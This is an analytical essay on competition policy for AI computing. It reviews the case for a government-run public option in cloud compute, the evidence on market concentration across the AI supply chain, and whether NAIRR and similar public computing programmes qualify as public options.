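# Narechania and Sitaraman's case for a public option in AI computing

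## The concentrated AI market and the proposal for a public option

A public option is a good or service that the government provides, usually at a set price, while private firms continue to sell their own. For example, Americans can send a parcel through the US Postal Service or a private courier. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, want the government to offer a public option for compute, the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence. They argue that a few firms control compute, and that the law should change the structure of the market before those firms can abuse their position.

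The proposal joins two lines of earlier work. In "Machine Learning as a Natural Monopoly" (2022), Narechania argued that machine learning has the traits of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. This is partly because the first application to win users collects data from them, which improves its predictions and attracts more users, whose data improve it further. A later rival lacks that data. Sitaraman had worked on the remedy. He wrote *The Public Option* (2019) with Anne Alstott, and in the same year he co-wrote a newspaper article suggesting a public option for AI.

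Sitaraman and Narechania published a short version of the argument, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2023. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) published the full version, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a year later in the Yale Law & Policy Review. They argue for "antimonopoly tools", meaning policies against the economic, political and social harms of concentrated markets. Antitrust law is one such tool, but they consider it insufficient.

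### The four layers

Narechania and Sitaraman start with the "AI stack", the industry's name for the supply chain behind AI. It has four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When somebody typed a question into ChatGPT in 2023, the application passed it to the model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. The description that follows is Narechania and Sitaraman's, and it dates mostly from 2023.

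At the bottom are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia had an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the GPU business for AI. Nvidia designs its chips but TSMC makes them, and Samsung was the only other company that could make chips as small and powerful. The smallest chips also require photolithography machines, which print the circuits. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells these machines, for up to $200 million each. Narechania and Sitaraman attribute this concentration to the difficulty of making chips. As chips grew more sophisticated, fewer firms could supply them.

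The next layer is cloud computing, which means renting servers over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had more than 30 percent of this market, Azure about 20 percent, and Google Cloud somewhat less. Data centres cost so much that, by one account quoted in the paper, only "countries and major companies" can build them. Switching providers is also expensive. A customer has to rework its software and find developers who know the new system, and the old provider may charge an "egress fee" for taking data out. Some businesses said that even a 20 percent discount elsewhere would not make them move. Large providers also benefit from network effects, because developers write software for the clouds with the most users, and that software attracts more users.

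The model layer takes in data, the models that developers train on it, and the means of reaching those models. Some developers let anyone download a model. Others sell access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other firms' software can send queries. Training demands a large investment before the first sale, good data are scarce, and the owners of once-free data have begun to charge for them. Adding Narechania's feedback loop to these costs, the authors expected that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models would emerge for each type of application. (A foundation model is a large general model that developers adapt to particular uses.)

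Applications are the most crowded layer, and new products appear constantly. But most of them depend on the layers below, where some firms also sell applications of their own. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and offers its own chatbot. Microsoft has a similar reach through its investment in OpenAI. A vertically integrated firm, meaning one that works in several layers, can charge its rivals more than it charges itself, serve them later, or copy their products.

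Some of these harms may already have occurred. Narechania and Sitaraman cite companies that accuse AWS of copying their products, and reports that TSMC put Apple ahead of other customers during a chip shortage. They concede that ASML, the purest monopoly in the stack, has not obviously abused its position so far. They also worry that, even without misconduct, the failure of one chip factory or one cloud would bring down everything above it in the stack.

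### Why rules in advance

Antitrust law already forbids monopolists from abusing their power. Narechania and Sitaraman think enforcement will come too late and be too narrow, and their best evidence is how the Supreme Court has treated claims of such abuse.

Since 1993, a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out a rival) has had to show that the predator was likely to recover its losses afterwards, which is hard to prove in time to matter. In a "price squeeze" case decided in 2009, independent internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices to use its lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with them in the wholesale market, and so no duty to leave them room to compete. A start-up that rents servers from a cloud company with its own competing model is in much the same position.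 A third doctrine would oblige the owner of an "essential facility", something rivals need and cannot duplicate, to share it on reasonable terms. In 2004 the Court declined either to recognise or to reject this doctrine.

Antitrust enforcement is also slow, because cases take years and enforcers must bring them firm by firm. Companies that might bring their own suits often depend on the supplier they would be suing. Meanwhile, customers become locked in, and a court may be unable to restore the earlier market. Narechania and Sitaraman add a political version of the same worry, the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators at first know too little about a technology to act, and by the time they know enough, the industry is strong enough to stop them.

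The opposing view, which its supporters call "permissionless innovation", is that government should wait for actual harm before it acts. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the likely harms are already visible, because AI products change quickly but the supply chain beneath them does not. Their argument depends on a forecast that the supply chain will stay that way. If it does shift, a rule written early may forbid something useful. They make some allowance for this risk. For instance, they would not force chips and cloud apart for now, because the two may work better under one owner. A public option is also less risky than a prohibition, because it leaves private firms free to organise themselves as they like.

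### Why open-source models would not be enough

Some scholars and companies expect open-source models, which outsiders can download and adapt, to break up concentration without any new rules. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt this, mainly because a start-up with a free model still needs chips and a cloud to run it, and the cloud's owner may sell a competing model. They cite the example of MongoDB, an open-source database that Amazon used as the basis for a competing service in 2019.

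The terms of "open" licences also vary widely. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires Meta's approval for any application with more than 700 million users. And a dominant firm may give software away for its own benefit. Google's Android is open source, which drew in developers and helped Google compete with Apple, but the market for phone operating systems still has only two serious competitors.

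Narechania and Sitaraman's other example is weaker. Meta developed and released PyTorch, a set of software tools for building models, and they argue that its popularity makes it easier for Meta to absorb outside research. That may be true, but a neutral foundation now manages PyTorch and anyone can help develop it, so benefiting from PyTorch does not make Meta a gatekeeper. The argument about chips and clouds is much stronger and does not need this example, because free models can bring competition to the model layer without changing the layers underneath.

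### What the authors propose

Narechania and Sitaraman group their tools under four headings. Industrial policy, here meaning public investment in domestic production, should help new and smaller chip firms where possible, so that subsidies do not just entrench the leaders. Utility-style regulation would apply the kind of rules that once governed railways and telephones. For example, it could ban cloud providers from owning businesses that depend on the cloud, require providers to treat all customers alike, and set standards that make switching easier. Public options would add a government provider to the market. Cooperatives would let the users of an AI business own and control it.

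Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public option first for cloud computing and second for data. A public body would offer computing to developers and other users who now have to rent it from AWS, Microsoft or Google. They expect this to restrain private prices and help researchers whose aims differ from a company's. They describe it as a complement or an alternative to regulation, and claim only that it would "marginally increase competition". They hope that the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to compute and data, could become such an option. A start-up that could train on large public datasets would depend less on the collections that big technology companies hold.

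### How concentrated the market is

The proposal rests on the premise that the AI market is concentrated, which not everybody accepts. Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, thinks the premise is plainly wrong. His *A critique of the call for public AI* responds to a 2024 paper by Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, and his main complaints concern staffing and cost. But he also calls AI one of the most fiercely competitive technology races private industry has seen, and cites as evidence the many people in the business who work more than 60 hours a week. He argues that talk of monopoly is premature because the industry has no clear path to profit yet.

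Long hours and heavy losses are weak evidence of whether the market is concentrated, since one would expect them in an open market and also in a race between a few very rich firms. Lockwood makes a better point when he asks which layer is supposed to be the oligopoly. His own remarks suggest that concentration varies by layer. He mentions AMD as a second seller of GPUs, and then asks what anyone would do about TSMC, since the chip designers all rely on its factories.

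Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, had already distinguished between the most capable models and the rest of the model layer. Training a leading model is very expensive (over $100 million for GPT-4, by one estimate), but each further answer costs little, so the average cost falls as a firm serves more customers. The market for the most capable models therefore tends towards natural monopoly, or at least towards a few firms that can set prices. Less capable models need less compute and more widely available expertise, and Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among them.

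They use Narechania's term but for a different reason. They judged the network effects from user data to be fairly minor at the time and relied mainly on fixed costs. The difference matters because a lead from user data grows by itself, whereas an investor with enough money can pay a fixed cost.

So far the model layer looks more like the second case. OpenAI was the clear leader in mid-2023, but it now shares the frontier with Anthropic and Google, and many more firms compete below them. Sitaraman has also softened his account. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, written after the Chinese firm DeepSeek had matched American models with far fewer resources, he called the model layer "more competitive" than chips and cloud, though he noted that even the newer firms were "well-resourced juggernauts". Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, still trail the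 best closed ones, but they give customers with simpler needs an alternative.

The evidence of concentration in the cloud market is mixed. Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that AWS had 26 percent of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Over the previous year, AWS had lost three percentage points and Google had gained three. SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI, entered the top ten with 3 percent, as did Anthropic with 2 percent. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, also had 2 percent, up from almost nothing around 2023.

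The three leaders together still held about 61 percent of the market. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*, their joint share was 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023 and 63 percent two years later, so newcomers have barely reduced it. But the market grew from $68 billion a quarter to $168 billion over those three years. These figures imply that quarterly spending with everyone outside the big three rose from about $27 billion to about $66 billion, which is enough to support real alternatives. Synergy's chief analyst told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation. The figures cover all cloud infrastructure, so the shares for AI computing alone may differ.

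The premise holds best for chips. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, still gives Nvidia a strategic position in advanced AI chips and their software, and points out that several competing models may all depend on the same chip supplier or cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own chips, which puts some pressure on Nvidia but none on TSMC or ASML. CoreWeave's rise illustrates Nvidia's power, since Vipra and Korinek noted that Nvidia had used preferential access to its chips to prop up new cloud firms like this one. A government-run cloud would have to buy its chips from the same few suppliers, so it would add a competitor to the cloud market, where newcomers are already appearing, and leave the chip market, the most concentrated layer, as it is.

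## How a government-run cloud could restrain private providers

Narechania and Sitaraman devote only about three pages of their article to public options. They expect a government-run cloud to bring four benefits. A cheaper alternative would discourage private providers from raising prices or letting their service get worse, and competition from those providers would keep the public service good. Having another supplier would make computing as a whole a little less fragile. Researchers would also get compute they can afford.

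Narechania and Sitaraman do not claim that these effects would be large. Competition would rise only "marginally", and the extra supplier would add to resilience "even if only slightly". In their closing summary, they also credit public options with "setting a price floor", which must be a slip, because a price floor is a minimum price and they describe a limit on how high private prices can go. Even "ceiling" would be too strong unless the government could serve every customer who came to it.

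### When a cheaper alternative lowers private prices

Suppose, in an example that is not Narechania and Sitaraman's, that a single private seller provides computing at a cost of $2 per unit, where a unit is one GPU running for one hour. At a price of P dollars, customers buy 100 − 10P units. The seller's profit is (P − 2)(100 − 10P), which is highest when P is 6, so it charges $6 and sells 40 units. Customers would pay more than the $2 cost for another 40 units, but less than $6, so they go without them.

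If a public body sells K units at $2 and these go to the customers who value them most, the private seller is left with a demand of 100 − K − 10P, and its most profitable price becomes 6 − K/20.

| Public units (K) | Private price | Private units sold | Total units used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | $5.90 | 39 | 41 |
| 20 | $5.00 | 30 | 50 |
| 80 | $2.00 | 0 | 80 |

Two public units barely lower the private seller's price. Twenty units, half of what the seller used to supply, lower it by a sixth. To bring the price down to cost, the public body would have to serve the whole market, which would leave no private seller to restrain.

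The result also depends on who gets the public units. If they go only to users who would not have paid $6, the private seller loses no customers and keeps charging $6. A lottery among everyone willing to pay $2 would not lower the price either, assuming the winners cannot resell. It would take away the same proportion of the seller's customers at every price, so $6 would still be the most profitable price. In this example, the price falls only if the public cloud takes the customers who would pay the most. Those might be well-funded AI companies, which are probably not the users a legislature has in mind.

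The public cloud's capacity and eligibility rules determine whether it lowers prices or only widens access, and these two aims compete. If 20 public units go to users who could not afford the private seller's price of $6 a unit, total use rises from 40 to 60. If they go to the customers willing to pay the most, the private seller sells ten fewer units and lowers its price to $5, so total use rises only to 50. Narechania and Sitaraman mention only one existing public option for compute, a supercomputer that Japan was building in 2023. It was meant for AI companies, so it could in principle have affected prices.

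The example is simpler than the real market, which has three large sellers and a number of newcomers. Prices may therefore start closer to cost, leaving less for a public cloud to achieve. The example also assumes that customers can switch providers freely, but many would find it hard to do so. And it assumes that the public body is as efficient as the private one and can buy chips without making them scarcer for everybody else. That last assumption fails in a shortage. If Nvidia can supply only so many GPUs, government purchases leave fewer for private clouds and do not increase the total supply. On the other hand, a government that could credibly promise to expand whenever private prices rose might hold them down with less capacity than the example requires.

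### The evidence from Minneapolis

The only empirical studies Narechania and Sitaraman cite for any of these effects are about waste collection. E. S. Savas, a scholar of public administration, studied Minneapolis, where city crews served part of the city and contracted private haulers served the rest. In 1977 he reported that the city's own service had become more productive and cost-efficient after it began competing directly with private haulers. In a 1981 article he argued that contractors give a city "a yardstick" for judging its own agency.

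These studies support the claim that private competition improves a public service. The proposal depends more on the reverse claim, that a public service restrains private firms. Minneapolis is poor evidence for that because its trash collection began as a public service. According to MinnPost's *Minneapolis thinks it has best trash hauling system around* (2011), city crews collected all the trash until the council brought in private haulers to reduce the number of city employees. Households also did not choose between the two. They paid the city regardless of who collected their trash, so a hauler could not win customers by charging less. The pressure on the crews presumably came from officials who could compare the two halves of the city.

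This kind of comparison has limits. The Metropolitan Council's *Study of Organized Refuse Collection in the Twin Cities Metropolitan Area* (1985) put the monthly cost to a household at $7.02 where Minneapolis's own crews collected and $5.18 where the contractor did. These averages ignore differences in service, but they suggest that the city's crews still cost about a third more, eight years after Savas's first study. Barcelona has tried something similar with only private firms, dividing the city into four zones and giving each to a different company. Bel and Sebő's *Introducing and enhancing competition to improve solid waste management in Barcelona* (2020) examined monthly costs from 2015 to 2018 and found that the competition had not been enough to make the firms' costs converge.

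Cloud computing also differs greatly from waste hauling. The Metropolitan Council counted at least 225 haulers in the region around Minneapolis, and about 79 percent of those that gave details had four trucks or fewer. A city that dislikes its contractor's price can look for another hauler or buy trucks, but a new cloud provider needs data centres full of scarce chips. Collection costs are fairly easy to compare between two halves of a city, whereas cloud providers are harder to compare because their chips, networks and software differ. And a public operation that covers half of one city is large in its market, while a public cloud of the same cost would be a tiny part of the world cloud market.

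A city that runs its own trucks knows what waste collection ought to cost. Bel and Sebő recommend that Barcelona consider a public operator for one of its zones partly because the experience would help the city supervise its contractors. A government that ran its own data centres might similarly learn what computing ought to cost.

### Bargaining with contractors

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, argued that a public cloud would increase competition even if it served only the government. They reason that a government able to do the work itself does not have to accept a bad offer from a private provider.

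Sitaraman and Pascal compare AI with defence contracting, where the Pentagon keeps returning to suppliers that are late and over budget because few other firms can do the work and it has already spent so much on existing projects. A sole supplier can demand concessions and charge more. If an agency could do the work in-house, they expect that contractors would have to offer better prices and take more care over deadlines. The agency's technical staff could also tell good bids from bad ones.

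Evidence from local services gives this some support. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *More Headaches than it's Worth*, an advocacy study critical of privatisation, points out that firms compete for a waste contract but face no direct competition once they have it. It concludes that governments control costs better if they keep their own expertise.

But the threat to take work in-house can only push a contractor's price down to what the government would spend doing the work itself. The Mackinac Center (1993), a free-market think tank, lists a study in which contractors cut the cost of maintenance support at air force bases by 13 percent, mainly by using a quarter fewer people. A contractor with that advantage could charge anything up to the in-house cost and still win the work. The meta-analyses that Bel and Sebő cite, however, find no significant difference in cost between public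 and private production of local services. Somebody would have to check the costs of computing separately.

It is also unclear from this argument how anyone except the government would benefit. If Amazon offers the Pentagon a discount to keep it as a customer, a start-up renting the same servers still pays the same price. Sitaraman and Pascal claim a benefit for the whole "AI ecosystem", but their reason concerns only the government's own purchases.

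Lockwood doubts that even the government would gain much. He asks for a single case in "leadership supercomputing", the building of the most powerful research machines, where the supplier was late because the government let it be. He thinks these projects run late because building a machine that nobody has built before is hard and risky, whoever does it. He also thinks Sitaraman and Pascal want two incompatible things, competitive prices and frontier technology. In his view, the government can expect competitive prices for what is already on the market, but if it wants to compete at the frontier, it will have to pay for the risk of new technology.

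Lockwood is probably right about first-of-a-kind machines, but much of the computing a government needs is ordinary. A public data centre would give an agency a real alternative when it wants to rent standard GPUs. Newer private clouds such as CoreWeave can do that too, though, without the government having to build them. The argument about judging bids is stronger. Lockwood himself praises the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation for decades of successful work with contractors, which suggests that a government can be a competent buyer without owning everything it uses.

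### Resilience and access

Two suppliers are safer than one only if they do not fail together. In waste collection, as Bel and Sebő explain, a private firm can step in when city workers strike, and the city can step in when the firm goes bankrupt. A government-run cloud would have some of this independence, since neither a fault in Amazon's software nor a decision by a company's owner would affect it. Sitaraman and Pascal worry about such decisions, citing Elon Musk's control over the Starlink satellite service during the war in Ukraine. But a public cloud would still depend on Nvidia and TSMC, so it would give little protection against a failure in the chip supply.

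A government-run cloud would also need spare capacity to take in other providers' customers during an outage. But it would tend to fill up if it charged less than private providers, and keeping machines idle does nothing to lower prices.

Lockwood scornfully calls the government's existing supercomputers "completely unresilient" compared with commercial ones, and asks what would happen to a public AI system when Congress failed to pass a budget. But a budget dispute is unlikely to coincide with a failure at Amazon, so even an unreliable public cloud could be a useful backup. The greater problem may be that few customers would want it as their main provider.

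Wider access is the easiest of the four benefits to achieve because private firms don't have to change their behaviour. But it may weaken the pressure on the public service to be good. A company that can afford a private cloud can leave a bad public one, while a university department that can't has to accept whatever the government offers. The users who gain the most from access therefore have the least power to improve the service. Something like Savas's yardstick might help, for instance if the public cloud had to publish its waiting times and failure rates beside those of private providers.

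### Separation and equal terms

Some of the harms that worry Narechania and Sitaraman have little to do with the price of compute. A cloud company could keep favouring its own models over a customer's no matter how many GPUs the government rented out. Structural separation, which would ban cloud providers from owning businesses that depend on the cloud, addresses this directly. It is also relatively easy to enforce, because regulators mainly have to check ownership.

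A separated provider could still turn customers away or charge some far more than others. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore add a nondiscrimination rule requiring cloud companies to accept all customers and publish uniform prices. They consider this rule second best on its own. To enforce it, regulators would have to audit the companies' dealings or wait for complaints from businesses that depend on them.

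Neither rule stops a provider from charging everybody the same high price, but a public option might. A nondiscrimination rule could also fix the weak point in the bargaining argument. Lockwood sarcastically asks, "So GSA prices for everyone?", referring to the General Services Administration, which negotiates prices for federal agencies. This could happen, because if providers had to treat all customers alike, a discount won by the government would also reach start-ups. Providers would then fight harder against giving the discount, since it would cost them much more.

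Lockwood objects to separation itself. Sitaraman and Pascal justify it by pointing to American law, which barred railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried. Lockwood replies that coal and railways each have many other uses, whereas a data centre is useless without GPUs, and a GPU is useless without a model to run. This may be a good reason to let one company design the parts together, but it does not make the gatekeeper less of a worry, because a customer that cannot do without a data centre is easier to exploit.

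His other objection is that AI companies could move to countries with lighter rules. A public option largely avoids this problem, since it puts no duties on private firms. But it would be harder for the government to carry out, because it needs people who can run a cloud that customers would choose to use, whereas separation and nondiscrimination rules need lawyers and auditors. A public option would work better alongside rules on interoperability, such as a common interface for different providers' services, because a cheap alternative puts little pressure on a provider whose customers cannot easily leave.

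### Public data and a research cooperative

The government would not have to ration a public option for data, because any number of companies can train on copies of the same dataset, whereas companies that share a GPU each get less of its computing power. But the technology giants could also add the public data to their private collections, so it would lower the barrier to entry for start-ups without removing the giants' advantage.

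Public datasets would also not include what companies learn from their own users, which is the source of Narechania's feedback loop. To address this, he and Sitaraman suggest requiring competitors to use federated learning, in which several parties train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Every participant would benefit from the improvements. This requirement would intrude on companies much more than publishing government data would, since they would have to help their rivals.

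The remaining alternative is a cooperative research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own and run together, with federal support. A cooperative's users own it, so no outside shareholders would profit from overcharging them. Narechania and Sitaraman quote the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who observed that cooperatives can avoid both the costs of monopoly and the costs of regulating a monopolist's rates. Researchers would also not have to fear a large platform taking their ideas.

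A cooperative's members would presumably decide how to share the machines, which might make it more responsive to them than a government agency would be. But a cooperative for researchers would do little for a start-up that pays too much for Azure. It could affect private prices only to the extent that it drew paying customers away from the private clouds, and many of its members would otherwise have gone without cloud computing.

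## Whether NAIRR and similar programmes are public options

Narechania and Sitaraman wanted the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to be "a true public option". They feared it would instead become a contract through which researchers buy compute from the dominant cloud companies, which would entrench those companies further. So far, NAIRR is a publicly funded coordinating office that gives researchers access to a mix of donated private resources and government-backed supercomputers, so it fits neither description.

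### Four questions

Narechania and Sitaraman's definition of a public option suggests asking of any programme who owns the machines, who runs them, who may use them, and at what price. They do not spell out what would make NAIRR a true public option.

Public provision differs from procurement in that the government owns and operates the servers itself. If Amazon owns and runs them, the government is an Amazon customer. Operating the servers also gives the government knowledge of costs that helps it bargain.

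A public computing programme's access rules and prices determine whether it competes with private providers. A supercomputer reserved for researchers would not necessarily lower private prices, even if it were wholly public. If companies can buy public computing at a published price, they can compare that price with a quote from Microsoft, which they cannot do if access is free but rationed.

### From the task force to the pilot

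A federal task force published the plan for NAIRR in January 2023. According to the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), the aim was to help researchers outside well-resourced companies and universities, who often could not do cutting-edge work. MeriTalk's *AI Task Force Asks Congress for $2.6B to Stand Up R&D Hub* reported that the task force wanted $2.6 billion from Congress over six years. Most of this, $2.25 billion, was for "resource providers", which would supply the computing and other resources. HPCwire quoted the reasoning for this figure, which was that new providers should come online every two years and last for six, so NAIRR would need three rounds of $750 million to stay up to date.

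That much money could have paid for a public option, at least for researchers. But the task force left ownership open. It listed "commercial cloud" among the possible resources. It also wanted at least one large supercomputer for machine learning, which NAIRR's operator could find among existing machines or buy through competitive bidding. Narechania and Sitaraman complained that this left unclear whether a public body would run it.

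The CREATE AI Act of 2023, a bill to establish NAIRR in law, was no clearer. It listed "on-premises, cloud-based, hybrid, and emergent resources" as one item and "public cloud providers" as another. In the industry, a "public cloud" usually means a private company's cloud that any customer can rent, so the second item most likely referred to AWS and its rivals. Narechania and Sitaraman inferred that the first item must cover something different, and that the bill might therefore require some computing from outside the oligopoly. This reading is generous, because a private firm can also supply an on-premises or hybrid system, and neither phrase required a public body to own or run anything.

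Congress did not pass the bill. Instead, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency in charge of NAIRR, began a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. The pilot used what 14 other federal agencies and 28 private and nonprofit organisations were willing to contribute. AWS provided computing, for example, while OpenAI and Anthropic provided access to their models. President Trump later revoked Biden's order, but the pilot continued, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

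The pilot has grown. NSF counted more than 400 research teams and educators in the first 18 months, and more than 800 research projects by September 2026. NSF gives no exact number of users, only "thousands of innovators and students".

### The operations centre and its $35 million

In September 2025, NSF invited proposals for a permanent NAIRR Operations Center. Its call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offered one award of up to $35 million in total for up to five years. Spread over the full five years, that is at most $7 million a year. The task force had wanted an average of $375 million a year for resource providers alone. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* incorrectly reported that NSF would spend $35 million a year on the center.

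The centre could not become a government-run cloud even with more money, because NSF specified in its call for proposals that the centre "will NOT be funded to acquire or operate the physical hardware" on which researchers do their work, apart from some supporting equipment. It also may not use the award to run competitions that select and fund new resources. Its job is to run the web portal, train users, and coordinate the organisations that have the machines.

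NSF announced on 1 September 2026 that the San Diego Supercomputer Center had won the competition to lead the NAIRR operations centre, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Both belong to state universities. The pilot would otherwise have expired in January 2026, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, and NSF now treats NAIRR as a lasting programme.

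NAIRR still has no law of its own. Senators from both parties reintroduced the CREATE AI Act on 29 April 2026, a year after House members introduced a companion bill. BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) records that the Senate sent it to committee the same day, and in September MeriTalk still described NAIRR as lacking permanent status. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

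The *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* would not turn NAIRR into a public option if the U.S. Congress passed it. Under the bill, NAIRR's function would be "to connect United States researchers and educators" to resources, which could come from federal agencies, states or private organisations. The programme's managers could charge fees as long as they kept a free tier, so NAIRR might at least have a price. But according to BillTrack50's summary, small businesses would be eligible only if they had received federal funding. A start-up funded entirely by investors would have to keep renting from a private cloud.

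### Sitaraman and Parek's four models

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, compared what governments around the world were doing. Their definition of public AI is broad. It covers any government effort to develop AI infrastructure, at any layer of the stack, including efforts that rely on private firms. They sorted these efforts into four models:

- **Outsourced provision:** the government obtains AI resources from private companies and makes them available to the public.
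- **Networked collaboration:** the government pays, and a network of universities and nonprofit research bodies designs and runs the resources.
- **State-corporate fusion:** the government works through companies that it owns, invests in or strongly influences, as in China and the United Arab Emirates.
- **Public options:** the government funds and runs the resources itself, alongside an independent private sector.

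Sitaraman and Parek think outsourcing is the quickest approach, but it leaves a government dependent on its suppliers and less able to understand what it is buying. University networks are relatively easy to set up because the institutions already exist, though they would need to become very large to compete with companies for talent. Fusion gives the state the most control over private firms, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether officials are acting for the public or for themselves. Public options create the most direct competition but need the most sustained investment.

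Narechania and Sitaraman classify the NAIRR pilot as outsourced provision because its resources were "primarily donations" from AI firms and other private bodies. This makes the pilot an odd example of a model that they define in terms of contracts. The classification also understates the government's own contribution, since NSF built the pilot partly on supercomputers it was already funding.

After September 2026 the label fits less well. Two state universities now coordinate NAIRR, and they will also work with NSF's new programme of state and regional AI hubs, which brings together universities, governments, companies and philanthropies. This arrangement looks more like networked collaboration. But NSF still has more than 25 private partners and intends to strengthen the partnership with them. NAIRR is now best described as a hybrid, in which universities coordinate the programme and private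 firms still supply an important part of the resources. Sitaraman and Parek allow for such mixtures, but neither part of this one is a public option in their sense.

### Whether NAIRR strengthens its donors

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research organisations that study the social effects of technology, criticised the plan in an October 2021 paper, *Democratize AI?*. Amba Kak of AI Now returned to the subject in 2024. They worried that NAIRR could strengthen the firms it relies on. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the 2021 paper and have much the same fear of entrenchment.

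This would most obviously happen if the government paid large sums to AWS, Microsoft and Google. In the pilot, however, the companies have mostly donated their resources. Even if NSF had paid for them, 800 research projects would account for very little of a cloud market worth $168 billion a quarter.

Habit is a more plausible route. A doctoral student who learns to work on one company's cloud will write software for it, and may take that software and a preference for that cloud to a later employer. Since switching clouds is expensive, a company could reasonably see donated computing as a cheap way to win future customers. Donors also decide what to give and when to stop, so a researcher whose work embarrasses a donor has reason to worry about the next allocation. Senator Cory Booker, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would ensure that "a small number of large companies" are not the only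 ones shaping AI research, but that will be hard to achieve with computing that some of those companies have donated.

Public ownership would not make researchers fully independent either. Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that programmes like NAIRR also need safeguards against interference by the governments that fund them. Her concern is reasonable. GovExec reported that NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025 because officials judged them too focused on diversity, and that the cancelled work included research on detecting deepfakes.

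### The case for partnership

The best argument for NAIRR's design is speed. The pilot opened a year after the task force reported, and hundreds of teams were using it 18 months later, while Congress was still considering the bill. It gave donated GPUs to researchers who needed them in 2024, whereas a new public data centre would have required an appropriation, a site and a long procurement, and might not have opened until 2028.

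Supporters can also point to existing expertise. The San Diego and Texas centres have run national research computers for decades. Even Lockwood acknowledges the Department of Energy's similarly long record at its national laboratories. In October 2026, Georgia Tech opened Nexus, an AI supercomputer built with NSF support and in partnership with the University of Illinois (Georgia Tech, 2026). Nexus combines traditional supercomputing with cloud-style services, and researchers across the United States can use it.

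However, in these partnerships private firms usually build the machine, and a laboratory or university then runs it for the public. Any government-run cloud would need such suppliers too. This record shows that public bodies can buy and operate advanced computers, which supports a public option at least as much as it supports relying on donated cloud credits.

Federal policy is nevertheless moving towards donations. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that the Genesis Mission, its programme to use AI in science, had secured more than $800 million in commitments from partners by July 2026, including computing credits, access to models and direct funding. In October, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and AI tools, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, according to AIP's science policy newsletter *The Week of Oct 12, 2026*.

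The October pledges come close to the $2.6 billion that the task force once wanted from Congress, but the two sums aren't equivalent. A credit costs the company less than its face value, particularly if the servers would otherwise sit idle, and the government is left with no machine once the credit runs out.

### Other programmes

The table applies the four questions to NAIRR and five other programmes.

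| Programme | Who owns the machines | Who runs them | Who may use them | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Private firms, universities and federal bodies | Each owner; state universities coordinate | US researchers and educators | Free in the pilot; the bill would allow fees |
| Empire AI (New York) | University consortium with state funding | The consortium | Researchers at partner institutions | Not on sale to other customers |
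| CalCompute (California) | Nobody yet; a state agency recommends public ownership | Nobody yet; the agency recommends public operation | Probably researchers and public-interest groups | Undecided |
| ABCI (Japan) | Public body | Public body | Researchers and companies | Usage fees |
| IndiaAI | Private firms | Private firms | Researchers and businesses in the programme | Discounted rates |
| Southeast consortium | Not announced | Not announced | Member universities | Not announced |

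Empire AI is Sitaraman and Parek's main example of networked collaboration. New York State provides money and leaves the technical decisions to scientists at the partner universities. The computing centre is in Buffalo, which has plentiful hydropower, and the state hopes the location will spread some of AI's economic benefits beyond New York City. Empire AI gives academics an alternative to the commercial clouds, but companies cannot switch to it.

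The Southeast Regional Superintelligence Computing Consortium may become something similar. ("Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's new word for AI.) The White House announced it on 8 October 2026, with 15 founding universities in ten states (Gregory 2026, *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*). Vanderbilt, where Sitaraman teaches, is one of them. The members plan to build and share computing for scientific research. According to Albertson (2026), in *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research*, they have "already collectively invested" about $1 billion, so this is past spending rather than a new fund.

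Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026) promises "a shared regional architecture" and coordinated access, but the founders have not announced who will own the machines. The consortium will resemble the cooperative research cloud that Narechania and Sitaraman proposed if the universities own and govern the machines jointly. If they instead use it to negotiate a joint contract with a cloud company, they will be outsourcing on a larger scale.

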